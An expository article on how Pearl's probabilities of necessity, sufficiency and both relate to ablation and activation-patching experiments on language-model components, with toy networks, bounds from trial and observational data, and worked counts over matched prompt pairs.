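# Probabilities of Necessity and Sufficiency Applied to Neural Network Internals

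## Interventions on a network and the causal model behind them

In causal inference, Judea Pearl defined the probability of necessity as the chance that an effect would have been absent without its cause, and the probability of sufficiency as the chance that introducing the cause would have produced the effect. He and Joseph Halpern later defined actual causation, which concerns whether one event caused another on a particular occasion. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it, use "necessary" and "sufficient" more loosely. They switch off part of a language model, or overwrite it with activity recorded on another input, then call the part necessary or sufficient for the behaviour based on the resulting output. Any comparison of the two usages has to start with what these experiments do to a network.

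### Components, the residual stream and the logit difference

A language model reads a text, the prompt, as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score, or logit, to every token that might come next. A fixed function then turns the logits into probabilities. Most current language models are transformers. At each position of the prompt a transformer keeps a vector of numbers, the residual stream, to which the parts of the network add. Attention heads bring in information from other positions. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) transform what is already there, one position at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write each layer as two additions. For the first layer:

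h₁ = h₀ + Attn₁(h₀) + MLP₁(h₀ + Attn₁(h₀))

Here h₀ encodes the tokens themselves, Attn₁ sums the outputs of the layer's heads, and the MLP layer reads the stream after the heads have written to it. The second layer does the same with h₁, and so on to the last. Unroll the recursion and the final stream is a plain sum: h₀ plus everything that any head or MLP layer wrote along the way. (A normalisation step also rescales the stream. For a fixed input it does little more than reweight the terms.)

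A component here is any part of the network that an experiment treats as one variable, such as a head, a single neuron, the output of a whole layer, or a direction or subspace in the space of activations. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that neurons and heads are already separate units in the network's computation, whereas finding a direction that cuts across neurons requires an extra tool, such as a trained classifier.

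Experiments usually measure the outcome by the logit difference, which is the score for the correct token minus the score for a chosen wrong one. Since the logits are a nearly linear function of the final stream, and the stream is a sum, the logit difference is nearly a sum of one term per component. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to probability for this reason. A component that adds 2 to the correct token's logit alone may raise that token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on what the other components contribute, but it adds 2 to the logit difference either way. The difference also stays the same when a component raises both logits equally.

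### One pair of prompts

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a small example from subject-verb agreement. A competent model gives "is" a higher logit than "are" after "The manager", and a lower one after "The managers". Here "The manager" is the clean prompt, which produces the behaviour under study, and "The managers" is the corrupted prompt, which differs as little as possible from the clean one but does not produce the behaviour. For both prompts, let L be the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are", so that L is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.

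The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Both prompts here are in English, mention the same occupation, and call for a verb, so components that handle these shared features behave alike on both, and swapping their activations between the prompts will not change L. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts of a model that handle the landmark, while pairing it with its Italian translation picks out the parts that register the language.

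### Ways of replacing an activation

Every intervention considered here runs the network on a prompt, overwrites one component's activation with a replacement value, and lets all later components compute from there. Ablation means overwriting with a value that should remove the component's contribution. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mueller regards this as poorly motivated unless zero is the component's default value, since writing zeros is a departure from normal for a head that usually writes some other constant. Mean ablation uses the component's average over many prompts. Resample ablation uses its value from another prompt, often one drawn at random. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used 15 alternative prompts for each test. On average the replacements brought the ablated layer's own contribution close to zero, but the effect varied considerably between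 replacements.

An intervention can also remove part of an activation. Suppose that a unit vector v encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Concept erasure replaces the activation vector h with h − (h·v)v, which removes the component along v and leaves the rest unchanged. To erase a subspace, one subtracts the projection of h onto it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, class concept erasure as a form of ablation. This is fairly natural because, in rotated coordinates where v is an axis, erasure is zero ablation of a single coordinate.

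An interchange intervention, or activation patching, sets a component to the value it takes on a specified source prompt. The researcher runs the source prompt and saves the activation, then runs a second prompt with the saved activation in place of the natural one. An interchange intervention can also be an ablation. For example, if a head takes its value from "The managers" while the network runs on "The manager", the swap removes the information that the subject is singular. Results can depend on the replacement value, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work, and on the metric.

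### Noising and denoising

With a matched pair, the swap can be made in either direction. Noising runs the clean prompt with a component set to its corrupted value. If L falls below zero, meaning the model now assigns "are" the higher probability after "The manager", the swap has broken the behaviour. Denoising runs the corrupted prompt with the component set to its clean value. If L rises above zero, the swap has restored the behaviour.

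Researchers often report how far the patch moved L, as a fraction of the gap between the two unpatched runs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the recovery from denoising as

(L(patched) − L(corrupted)) / (L(clean) − L(corrupted))

and cuts off values below 0 or above 1. Partial recovery needs some care. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch which merely damages the model flattens its preferences, and on the corrupted prompt, where L starts well below zero, flattening alone raises L. Damage of that sort would tend to push L towards zero, not past it.

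Noising and denoising are asymmetric. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high score for "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising the head, the neuron, or the encoding of either word breaks the completion. Denoising one part at a time restores it only at the neuron. Denoising the head alone fails because "Peace" is still corrupted, whereas the neuron's clean value already reflects a clean head and two clean words. A denoised component's value therefore includes the effects of everything upstream that fed it on the clean prompt, so restoring the completion is little evidence of what the component could do with corrupted inputs.

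### The forward pass as a structural causal model

Pearl's definitions apply to structural causal models, for which McGrath and colleagues give the standard form. A model has exogenous variables U, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables V. It also has a set F of deterministic functions, one for each endogenous variable, that compute each variable's value from the values of other variables. A probability distribution P(u) gives the probability of each setting of U, which is called a context. Given a context, the functions determine the value of every endogenous variable.

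The operation do(Z = z′) replaces the equation for Z with the constant z′ and keeps every other equation. Variables upstream of Z keep their values, while those downstream can change. This differs from observing that Z equals z′. A head may take its "plural" value only on prompts with plural subjects, so we can infer from observing that value that the prompt has a plural subject. The do-operation instead gives the head its "plural" value while the prompt still has the singular subject "The manager".

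A forward pass, one run of the network from prompt to logits, fits the definition of a causal model. Asiaee writes a small network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where the input X is the only exogenous variable and the activations and output are endogenous. Each prompt is therefore one context, and fixing the prompt and the intervention determines the activations and logits. Sampling the next token would add another exogenous variable, but experiments that measure only the logits stop before that step.

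In each row below, H is the output of one head, and all the interventions except concept erasure replace that output outright.

| Intervention | Prompt that the network runs on | In do-notation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | clean | do(H = 0) |
| Mean ablation | clean | do(H = average of H over many prompts) |
| Resample ablation | clean | do(H = value of H on some other prompt) |
| Noising | clean | do(H = value of H on the corrupted prompt) |
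| Denoising | corrupted | do(H = value of H on the clean prompt) |
| Concept erasure | clean | do(H·v = 0), the rest of H unchanged |

Concept erasure differs slightly from the other interventions because the vector it produces still depends on the prompt. It becomes an ordinary do-operation only after a change of variables that makes H·v a separate variable. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory of interventions partly to cover quantities like H·v that are spread across many neurons.

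In a neural network, unlike the usual subjects of causal inference, every function in F is known. An epidemiologist has to conjecture the equations and can never give the same patient both the drug and the placebo under identical conditions. Someone with a copy of the network can rerun the same context as often as needed with one activation changed. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies because researchers can measure and set a network's variables exactly. However, the known equations describe the network's own computation, and McGrath and colleagues state that they do not claim that networks form causal models of their training data.

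The researcher still has to choose which parts of the network to treat as variables and which distribution over prompts, P(u), to use. The network's weights do not determine which prompts an experiment should average over. Asiaee asks evaluators to declare both the prompt distribution and the distribution of interventions, because changing either one changes the claim. For example, the claim that a network agrees with a simplified model of it is weaker when one swaps each variable with probability 0.1 than when one does so with probability 0.5.

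### The common rule

Researchers usually treat ablation as a test of necessity and patching as a test of sufficiency. Barez and colleagues still do so in their 2026 appendix on causal inference. They call a component S necessary for a behaviour B if B disappears when S is removed, which they test by ablation. They call S sufficient if B occurs when only S is active, which they test by patching the clean activation of S into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda instead distinguish the tests by the direction of patching. In their account, noising shows which activations were necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising shows which were sufficient to restore it. They add that neither finding implies the other.

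These versions do not quite agree. Noising is a form of patching, so "patching tests sufficiency" can be true of at most one direction of patching. "Only S is active" does not describe a denoising run either, because every other component is also active, at the value computed from "The managers", while S carries a value that an entirely clean network computed. The rule is also all-or-nothing, whereas the measurements are graded. Barez and colleagues themselves say that a circuit (a subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out a task) typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour.

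A claim must also specify which prompts it covers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a patching experiment establishes an average shift in the output over prompts, whereas necessity means that, for a specific input, the output would have been different without S. Assessing necessity requires a model that specifies what stays fixed while S changes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) likewise holds that necessity and sufficiency make sense only relative to the interventions and contexts tested. For a simplified one-block network, *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that success under patching and failure under ablation depend on two generally unrelated quantities, neither of which bounds the other without further assumptions. Its ablations alter weights, not activations,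 so the theorem does not carry over directly to every experiment in the table, but it is still a reason not to assume that the two tests measure the same property. The rule can be confirmed or refuted only once it specifies what counts as removing S, which prompts it covers, and what else is held fixed.

### A three-head example

A toy network makes the issue concrete. Three heads, H₁, H₂ and H₃, each write one number into the logit difference, and the rest of the network adds a constant b:

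L = b + H₁ + H₂ + H₃

The output counts as correct ("is") when L is above zero. In the terminology of *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, each prompt is a context. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* has a toy network with the same kind of threshold.

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), the network's output is treated as "true" whenever it exceeds zero. A threshold is useful because Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency concern effects that either occur or do not. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses only Boolean equations for the same kind of analysis.

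Let b be −2 on both prompts, so the rest of the network favours "are". On "The manager" the heads write 3, 0.5 and 0.5, so L = 2. On "The managers" they write nothing, so L = −2.

| Head | Value on clean prompt | Value on corrupted prompt | L after noising | L after denoising | Recovery from denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| H₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1/8 |
| H₃ | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1/8 |

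By the common rule, H₁ is both necessary and sufficient, and the other two heads are neither. Classifying the heads is harder if two of them can each clear the threshold alone, or if H₃ takes the output of H₁ as an input and writes more when H₁ writes less. Changing only the constant b can also change the result. If b is lowered to −3.75, L is 0.25 on the clean prompt. Noising any one of the three heads then takes L below zero, and denoising any one of them fails to bring it above zero. All three heads are then necessary and none is sufficient, although each writes exactly what it wrote before and recovers the same fraction of the gap.

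## Probability of necessity, of sufficiency, and of both

The common rule gives a single yes-or-no answer for each component. Pearl's 1999 article *Probabilities of causation* instead treats necessity and sufficiency as probabilities over a population of cases. He defines them separately because one can be high while the other is low. Most of his cases are people, and the causes are drugs, exposures and gunshots.

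### The three definitions

Let X and Y be variables with two values each. Write x when the cause is present and x′ when it is absent, y when the effect is present and y′ when it is absent. The phrase "y under x" means that Y would take the value y after do(X = x), with the context unchanged. A vertical bar means "given". The definitions are:

PN = P(y′ under x′ | x, y)

PS = P(y under x | x′, y′)

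PNS = P(y under x and y′ under x′)

The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of cases, among those in which cause and effect both occurred, where the effect would have been absent without the cause. Suppose a patient took a drug and died, and the family sues the manufacturer. The court knows both facts but not whether the patient would have lived without the drug. Under the usual civil standard of "more probable than not", the family needs a PN above one half.

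The probability of sufficiency is the share of cases with neither the cause nor the effect in which introducing the cause would have produced the effect. For example, a policy maker deciding whether to allow a new exposure wants to know how many healthy, unexposed people would fall ill if exposed. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of the whole population that would show the effect with the cause and would not show it without the cause.

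Pearl's example of a fire shows how PN and PS differ. A fire needs both a struck match and oxygen, so each has a PN of 1. If the two occur independently, the PS of the match is the probability that oxygen is present, which is close to 1. The PS of the oxygen is the probability that somebody strikes a match, which is usually tiny. This is why "somebody struck a match" explains the fire better than "there was oxygen in the room".

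PN and PS also respond differently to changes elsewhere in the system. Adding something that sometimes blocks the effect independently of the cause, such as an antidote handed out at random, lowers PS but leaves PN unchanged, because PN covers only cases in which the effect occurred. Adding an independent alternative cause lowers PN but leaves PS unchanged, because PS covers only cases in which the effect was absent and the alternative was therefore inactive. PS is high when x sets off a process capable of producing y, while PN is high when nothing else would have produced y.

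### Four types of case

In a deterministic model, a context fixes what Y would be under x and also what it would be under x′. There are four combinations. Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data*, give them these names:

| Type | Y under x | Y under x′ |
|---|---|---|
| Complier | y | y′ |
| Always-taker | y | y |
| Never-taker | y′ | y′ |
| Defier | y′ | y |

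An always-taker, in this usage, is a case that shows the effect either way, whether or not it took anything.

PNS is the share of compliers among all cases. PN is their share among the cases with x and y, which are all either compliers or always-takers. PS is their share among the cases with x′ and y′, which are all either compliers or never-takers.

An identity connecting the three follows quickly. Every complier either had the cause or did not. A complier who had it showed the effect, and one who did not have it did not show the effect. (This step relies on what Pearl calls consistency: setting X to the value it already has changes nothing.) The compliers therefore split into those in the group with x and y, whose share of the population is P(x, y)·PN, and those in the group with x′ and y′, whose share is P(x′, y′)·PS. Adding them gives

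PNS = P(x, y)·PN + P(x′, y′)·PS

The two weights usually sum to less than 1 because they leave out cases with the cause but not the effect and cases with the effect but not the cause. PNS can be very small while PN is large, for example when a rare disease has few other causes.

### Why a trial does not measure them

A randomised trial that gives a drug to some people and withholds it from others estimates two probabilities, p₁ = P(y under x) and p₀ = P(y under x′). Whether a person is a complier depends on how they would respond both with and without the drug, but the trial shows only one of these responses. A larger trial estimates p₁ and p₀ more precisely but still shows only one response per person.

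Pearl uses a bet on a fair coin to show how much this matters. Let x be a bet on heads, x′ a bet on tails, and y a win. In one version, the bettor wins by guessing correctly. If the coin lands heads, a bet on heads wins and a bet on tails loses, so the case is a complier. If it lands tails, the case is a defier. Half the cases are compliers, so PNS is 1/2. If someone bet heads and won, the coin must have landed heads, so a bet on tails would have lost. PN is therefore 1, and PS is 1 by the same reasoning.

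In the other version, a bookie watches the coin, ignores the bet, and pays out on heads. Half the cases are now always-takers and half are never-takers, so PN, PS and PNS are all zero. In both versions, each bet wins half the time (p₁ = p₀ = 1/2), so no trial, however large, could tell the versions apart. Calculating PN from the trial's results requires knowing the mechanism or assuming something about it.

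### Bounds from experimental and observational data

The two numbers from a trial still rule out some values. Compliers are among the cases that would show y under x, so PNS cannot exceed p₁. They are also among those that would show y′ under x′, so it cannot exceed 1 − p₀. For the lower limit, note that p₁ counts compliers and always-takers, while p₀ counts always-takers and defiers. Subtracting, p₁ − p₀ is the share of compliers minus the share of defiers, and PNS must be at least that large. Hence

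max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, obtained this and the bounds below by linear programming. They assigned an unknown probability to each combination of X and the two responses, required these probabilities to agree with the data, and found the largest and smallest values that each quantity could then take. The bounds are sharp, meaning that for every value within them, there is a causal model that fits the data and in which the quantity takes that value.

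Trial data alone put no limits on PN or PS. Both quantities concern people who came to have or lack the cause in the ordinary course of events, and the trial does not show who those people are. Observational data do. They give the frequencies of the four combinations of X and Y among people left to choose for themselves. With both kinds of data the bounds are:

| Quantity | Lower bound: the largest of | Upper bound: the smallest of |
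|---|---|---|
| PNS | 0; p₁ − p₀; P(y) − p₀; p₁ − P(y) | p₁; 1 − p₀; P(x, y) + P(x′, y′); p₁ − p₀ + P(x, y′) + P(x′, y) |
| PN | 0; (P(y) − p₀) / P(x, y) | 1; (1 − p₀ − P(x′, y′)) / P(x, y) |
| PS | 0; (p₁ − P(y)) / P(x′, y′) | 1; (p₁ − P(x, y)) / P(x′, y′) |

Adding observational data can narrow the bounds considerably. In a made-up example from Li and Pearl, 53 per cent of people assigned a vaccine escaped infection, against 48 per cent of those assigned none. The trial alone puts PNS between 0.05 and 0.52, so the vaccine could protect anywhere from almost nobody to about half the population. In a later survey of 1,500 people who chose for themselves whether to be vaccinated, only 20 per cent had escaped infection. Combining the survey with the trial narrows the range for PNS to between 0.33 and 0.41.

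Tian and Pearl's own example, also with invented numbers, is about the lawsuit. In the trial, 1.6 per cent of patients assigned the drug die, compared with 1.4 per cent of those assigned no drug. The manufacturer points to this small difference. Half of the patients who choose for themselves take the drug. Of these users, 0.2 per cent die, compared with 2.8 per cent of non-users. The drug looks slightly harmful in the trial but harmless, perhaps even protective, among patients who choose for themselves.

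Together they decide the case in the family's favour. According to the trial, 1.4 per cent of the whole population would die if nobody took the drug. The non-users who died account for all of that, since 2.8 per cent of half the population is 1.4 per cent of the whole. So none of the patients who chose the drug would have died without it, and the drug killed every user who died. The lower bound on PN is (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1.

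PS concerns a different patient, one who has avoided the drug so far and survived, and measures that person's risk of dying if they start taking it. Neither death rate for drug takers (0.2 per cent among the users, 1.6 per cent in the trial) measures this risk, because neither study examined such people separately. The bounds put the risk between 0.2 and 3.1 per cent.

### Exogeneity and monotonicity

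A cause is exogenous, in Tian and Pearl's sense, if the cases that have it respond as the whole population would if everyone had it, and the cases that lack it respond as the whole population would if no one had it. Formally, P(y under x) = P(y | x) and P(y under x′) = P(y | x′). Random assignment makes a cause exogenous within a trial. The drug in the lawsuit is not exogenous, because the patients who would have died anyway all avoided it.

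With exogeneity, p₁ and p₀ are enough to bound all three quantities. The bounds on PN are those on PNS divided by p₁, and the bounds on PS are those on PNS divided by 1 − p₀. A stronger assumption turns this into an exact relation. Suppose that a case's type, complier or otherwise, is independent of whether the case had the cause. Then compliers make up the same share of the cases with x as of the whole population, and a fraction p₁ of the cases with x show y, so

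PN = PNS / p₁ and PS = PNS / (1 − p₀)

The stronger assumption does not narrow any of the intervals. It also cannot be tested, unlike ordinary exogeneity, which can be checked by comparing a trial with observational data.

Under exogeneity, PN is at least 1 − p₀/p₁, so PN exceeds one half if exposure more than doubles the risk. Courts have often required a doubled risk before holding a defendant responsible. Tian and Pearl point out that this requirement is conservative, because 1 − p₀/p₁ is only a lower bound and PN may exceed one half even when the risk less than doubles.

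Monotonicity is the assumption that there are no defiers: in no context does introducing the cause remove the effect. Epidemiologists call it "no prevention". It fixes PNS from the trial alone, because with no defiers p₁ − p₀ is exactly the share of compliers. If observational data are available too, PN and PS equal the fractions in the lower-bound column of the table. If the cause is also exogenous, these simplify to

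PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ and PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Epidemiologists knew both formulas long before Pearl, as the excess risk ratio and the relative difference. Pearl identified the assumptions under which they can be read as probabilities of causation. The first formula gives a PN of 0.125 when applied to the trial in the lawsuit, where the true value is 1, because exogeneity does not hold there.

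Pearl also applies them to leukaemia deaths among children in southern Utah, who lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada. There were 30 deaths among about 69,000 children with high exposure to fallout and 16 among about 59,000 with low exposure. If both assumptions hold, the probability that a child who died after high exposure died because of it (PN) is about 0.375, which falls short of the "more probable than not" standard. PS and PNS are both about 1.6 in ten thousand. PS is far smaller than PN because high exposure would have killed very few of the children who had low exposure and survived.

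Whether monotonicity holds depends on the mechanism. Pearl cites an objection by the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland that radiation might benefit some people, since doctors use it to treat cancer. Data can refute the assumption but not establish it. If there are no defiers, P(y) must lie between p₀ and p₁, so a value outside that range means the population contains defiers. In the vaccine example, P(y) is below the range, as only 20 per cent of the people who chose for themselves escaped infection, against 48 and 53 per cent in the trial. If the trial and the survey describe the same population, the vaccine must have harmed some people.

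### An example with 0.8 and 0.3

Suppose P(y under x) = 0.8 and P(y under x′) = 0.3 in a trial. PNS is then at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and at most min(0.8, 1 − 0.3) = 0.7. The table shows three populations that would produce these results. Its last two rows assume that a case's type is independent of whether it had the cause.

| | No defiers | Some defiers | As many defiers as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
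| Compliers (PNS) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Always-takers | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Never-takers | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Defiers | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| PN = PNS / 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| PS = PNS / 0.7 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 1 |

Under exogeneity, PN lies between 0.625 and 0.875 and PS between 0.714 and 1. Under monotonicity, the first column applies, and every quantity is at the lower end of its range, even though assuming that the cause never prevents the effect sounds favourable to the cause. This is because the trial fixes the proportion of compliers minus the proportion of defiers at 0.5, so every defier must be offset by an extra complier. Monotonicity rules out defiers, which leaves as few compliers as the data allow.

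Without exogeneity, the same trial can support different conclusions. Suppose that, outside the trial, half the population has the cause. The combinations (x, y) and (x′, y′) each make up 45 per cent of the population, and the other two make up 5 per cent each. The combined bounds now put PNS between 0.5 and 0.6, PN between 0.44 and 0.56, and PS between 0.67 and 0.78. The new range for PN lies entirely below the range under exogeneity. Half the people who have the cause would have shown the effect without it, compared with a tenth of the people who lack the cause, so many of those who have both the cause and the effect would have shown the effect anyway.

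### Logical conditions and average effects

In logic, x is necessary for y if y never occurs without x, and sufficient for y if y always occurs with x. A single exception refutes either claim. In the example, x is neither necessary nor sufficient in this sense, because in every column of the table 30 per cent of people would show y without x and 20 per cent would lack y even with it. PN and PS can still be high despite such exceptions, because they measure how often a dependence holds.

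Logical conditions also do not describe the effects of interventions. If the barometer falls before every storm, a falling barometer is logically necessary for a storm, but holding the needle still would not prevent one, so its PN is zero. According to Pearl, the main weakness of the logical accounts is that their notation does not distinguish stable mechanisms from passing regularities.

The average causal effect is p₁ − p₀, the difference that a trial estimates. It equals the share of compliers minus the share of defiers, so opposite effects cancel. In the first coin bet it is zero, although the choice of bet decided the outcome every time. The average effect also covers everyone, whereas PN covers only cases in which both the cause and the effect occurred. The drug in the lawsuit has an average effect of 0.002 and a PN of 1. The average shift in output measured in a patching experiment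 is an average causal effect.

### More than two values, and tighter bounds

Many causes and effects take more than two values. Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect*, consider an elderly cancer patient who wants to know the joint probability of dying under surgery, staying the same under chemotherapy and being cured under radiation. In their invented trial, each of these outcomes has a probability above 0.6. The trial data alone are consistent with any joint probability from 0 to about 0.61, since there may be no patients who would respond in all three ways. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves that a set of closed-form bounds for such multivalued cases is sharp. For continuous outcomes, *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) defines a general probability of necessity that avoids losing information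 by splitting the outcome at a threshold.

Other work narrows the intervals by using more causal knowledge. *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li, 2026) uses covariates, which describe the cases, and mediators, which lie between cause and effect. The method in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) needs only part of the causal diagram. Across 1,000 simulated distributions with six covariates, it cut the average width of the interval for PNS from 0.40 to 0.32, which is still wide.

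All the definitions above assume that the context determines the outcome. Pearl showed that if the context determines only the probability of y, experimental results no longer determine a single value of PN, even within a fully specified model. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) derives sharp bounds on PNS for such models, assuming that the cause does not make the effect less likely in any context. This problem does not arise for a network run without sampling.

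## Measuring these probabilities in a network that can be rerun

A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, so two runs are enough to tell whether the prompt is a complier, an always-taker, a never-taker or a defier. PN, PS and PNS can then be calculated by counting prompts, whereas Pearl could usually only bound them for patients.

### Which experiment measures which probability

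Pearl's definitions require a cause with two values. For a matched pair of prompts, let x mean that the head has its activation from the clean prompt, and x′ that it has its activation from the corrupted prompt. The activations differ from pair to pair, so x and x′ specify only which prompt the activation comes from. Let y mean that the model succeeds, defined as a logit difference L above zero. Without any intervention, every clean prompt has x and every corrupted prompt has x′.

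PN concerns cases with x and y, which here are the clean prompts on which the model succeeds. It is the share of them that would fail under x′, with the head at its corrupted value and the prompt unchanged. Noising is exactly that run. PS concerns cases with x′ and y′, the corrupted prompts on which the model fails, and it is the share of them that would succeed under x. Denoising is that run. So

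PN = (clean successes that noising turns into failures) / (clean successes)

PS = (corrupted failures that denoising turns into successes) / (corrupted failures)

The direction of the swap therefore decides which probability an experiment measures, regardless of whether the researcher calls it ablation or patching. Zero ablation on clean prompts also measures a PN, except that x′ now means "the head writes zeros". Heimersheim and Nanda treat zero and mean ablation as kinds of patching and group them with noising, since in each case the researcher looks for what breaks the behaviour. The common rule that ablation tests necessity and patching tests sufficiency is right only when the patching is denoising.

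| Experiment | Cases counted | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| Noising a component | clean successes | PN of the component |
| Zero or mean ablation | clean successes | PN, with "absent" meaning zero or the mean |
| Denoising a component | corrupted failures | PS of the component |
| Noising everything outside a circuit | clean successes | PN of the rest of the network |

The last row is a little surprising. To confirm a circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend noising every component outside it and checking that the behaviour survives. They describe this as a test that the circuit is sufficient, but in Pearl's terms it shows that the rest of the network has a low PN. Measuring the circuit's PS would require running corrupted prompts with the circuit set to its clean values. In the three-head network the two runs give the same L because they compute the same sum. In a real network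 they can differ, because when the researcher noises the components outside the circuit, later parts of the circuit compute from a mixture of clean and corrupted inputs, whereas in a denoising run they carry fully clean values.

With a single pair of prompts, PN and PS can only be 0 or 1. In the three-head example, H₁ has a PN and a PS of 1, and after b falls to −3.75 each head has a PN of 1 and a PS of 0. Over a larger set of pairs, PN and PS are proportions. *THEIA* (2026) contains a real example, from a network that learns a logic with three truth values, "true", "false" and "unknown". The experiment used pairs of inputs whose right answers were "true" and "unknown", and kept only the pairs on which the network got both right. Copying one internal vector from the "unknown" run into the "true" run changed the prediction from "true" to "unknown" in all 4,719 eligible pairs, across five random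 seeds, so the vector's PN for the answer "true" is 1 on those pairs.

### One hundred pairs

For example, a model might be tested on 100 matched pairs of prompts, succeeding on every clean prompt and failing on every corrupted one. Noising a certain head makes it fail on 30 of the clean prompts, and denoising that head makes it succeed on 70 of the corrupted prompts.

| | Head at its clean value | Head at its corrupted value |
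|---|---|---|
| 100 clean prompts | 100 successes (no intervention) | 70 successes (noising) |
| 100 corrupted prompts | 70 successes (denoising) | 0 successes (no intervention) |
| All 200 prompts | 170 successes | 70 successes |

PN is 30/100 = 0.30 and PS is 70/100 = 0.70. Thirty of the clean prompts and 70 of the corrupted ones are compliers, so PNS over all 200 prompts is 100/200 = 0.50. The identity linking PN, PS and PNS gives the same value, since 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.50.

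PNS is calculated over individual prompts, each with its own two outcomes, so it is not the share of pairs that pass both tests. That share can't be determined from the totals, because the 30 pairs in which noising broke the behaviour may or may not be among the 70 in which denoising restored it. The number of pairs that pass both tests could be anything from 0 to 30. The PNS value of 0.50 depends on giving clean and corrupted prompts equal weight. If nine prompts in ten were clean, PNS would be 0.34 with the same PN and PS.

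These values were found without a formula, but the bounds that Tian and Pearl derived for patients provide a check. The bottom row of the table corresponds to a trial with p₁ = 0.85 and p₀ = 0.35, which alone places PNS between 0.50 and 0.65. The runs without intervention correspond to an observational study. In those runs, P(y) = 0.5 and no prompt combines x with y′ or x′ with y, so the upper bound p₁ − p₀ + P(x, y′) + P(x′, y) falls to 0.50, the same as the lower bound. The combined bounds on PN and PS also narrow to single values, 0.30 and 0.70 respectively.

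The bounds close because the example can't contain defiers. A defier would fail with the head at its clean value and succeed with the head at its corrupted value, but every clean prompt succeeds with its own value and every corrupted prompt fails with its own. An epidemiologist has to assume monotonicity, but here it follows from how the researcher chose the prompts. Keeping only the pairs on which the model behaves as expected in both unpatched runs, as in *THEIA*, guarantees it.

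The purely observational formula greatly overstates PN here. If the head's value were exogenous, PN would equal (P(y | x) − P(y | x′)) / P(y | x), which is (1 − 0)/1 = 1 in the unpatched runs. That would attribute the whole difference between the clean and corrupted prompts to the head. However, the prompt is a common cause of the head's value and the outcome, so when the head has its clean value in an unpatched run, every other component does too. Tian and Pearl give a correction for such cases, which adds (P(y | x′) − p₀) / P(x, y) to the observational formula if there are no defiers. Here the correction is (0 − 0.35)/0.5 = −0.70, which lowers PN from 1 to 0.30.

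A subtler mistake is to take p₁ and p₀ from the right runs but put them into the formulas for an exogenous cause. This gives (0.85 − 0.35)/0.85 ≈ 0.59 for PN and (0.85 − 0.35)/0.65 ≈ 0.77 for PS, which are both too high. PN and PS depend on which value the head naturally takes on each prompt, and intervening on every prompt does not make that value exogenous.

### What to settle before counting

These counts mean little until the researcher defines success. It could mean that the model gives "is" a higher probability than "are", or that it gives "is" the highest probability of any token. A head might have a high PN under the second definition and a low PN under the first, if noising it lets a third token overtake both words while "is" stays ahead of "are".

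The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of event. Most patching studies report a score such as the recovered fraction of the gap in L. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, notes that these scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because a patch may overshoot the clean behaviour or move the model away from it. Averaging the scores does not give PS. Suppose L is 2 on every clean prompt and −2 on every corrupted one, so that a patch must recover more than half the gap to bring L above zero. A head that recovers 40 per cent of the gap on every prompt has a PS of 0, while one that recovers the whole gap on 40 per cent of the prompts and nothing on the rest has the same average recovery but a PS of 0.4. PN and PS also depend on how far the model's clean and corrupted outputs are from the threshold, as lowering b showed in the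 three-head network.

The definition also has to specify x′, the value that replaces the head's original one. With matched pairs, the researcher sets x′ by choosing the corrupted prompt. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, used one kind of corrupted prompt that changed which symbol marks the correct answer and another that changed the content of the correct option. A component that tracks the symbols could have a high PN with the first kind and a PN near zero with the second, and both figures would be correct.

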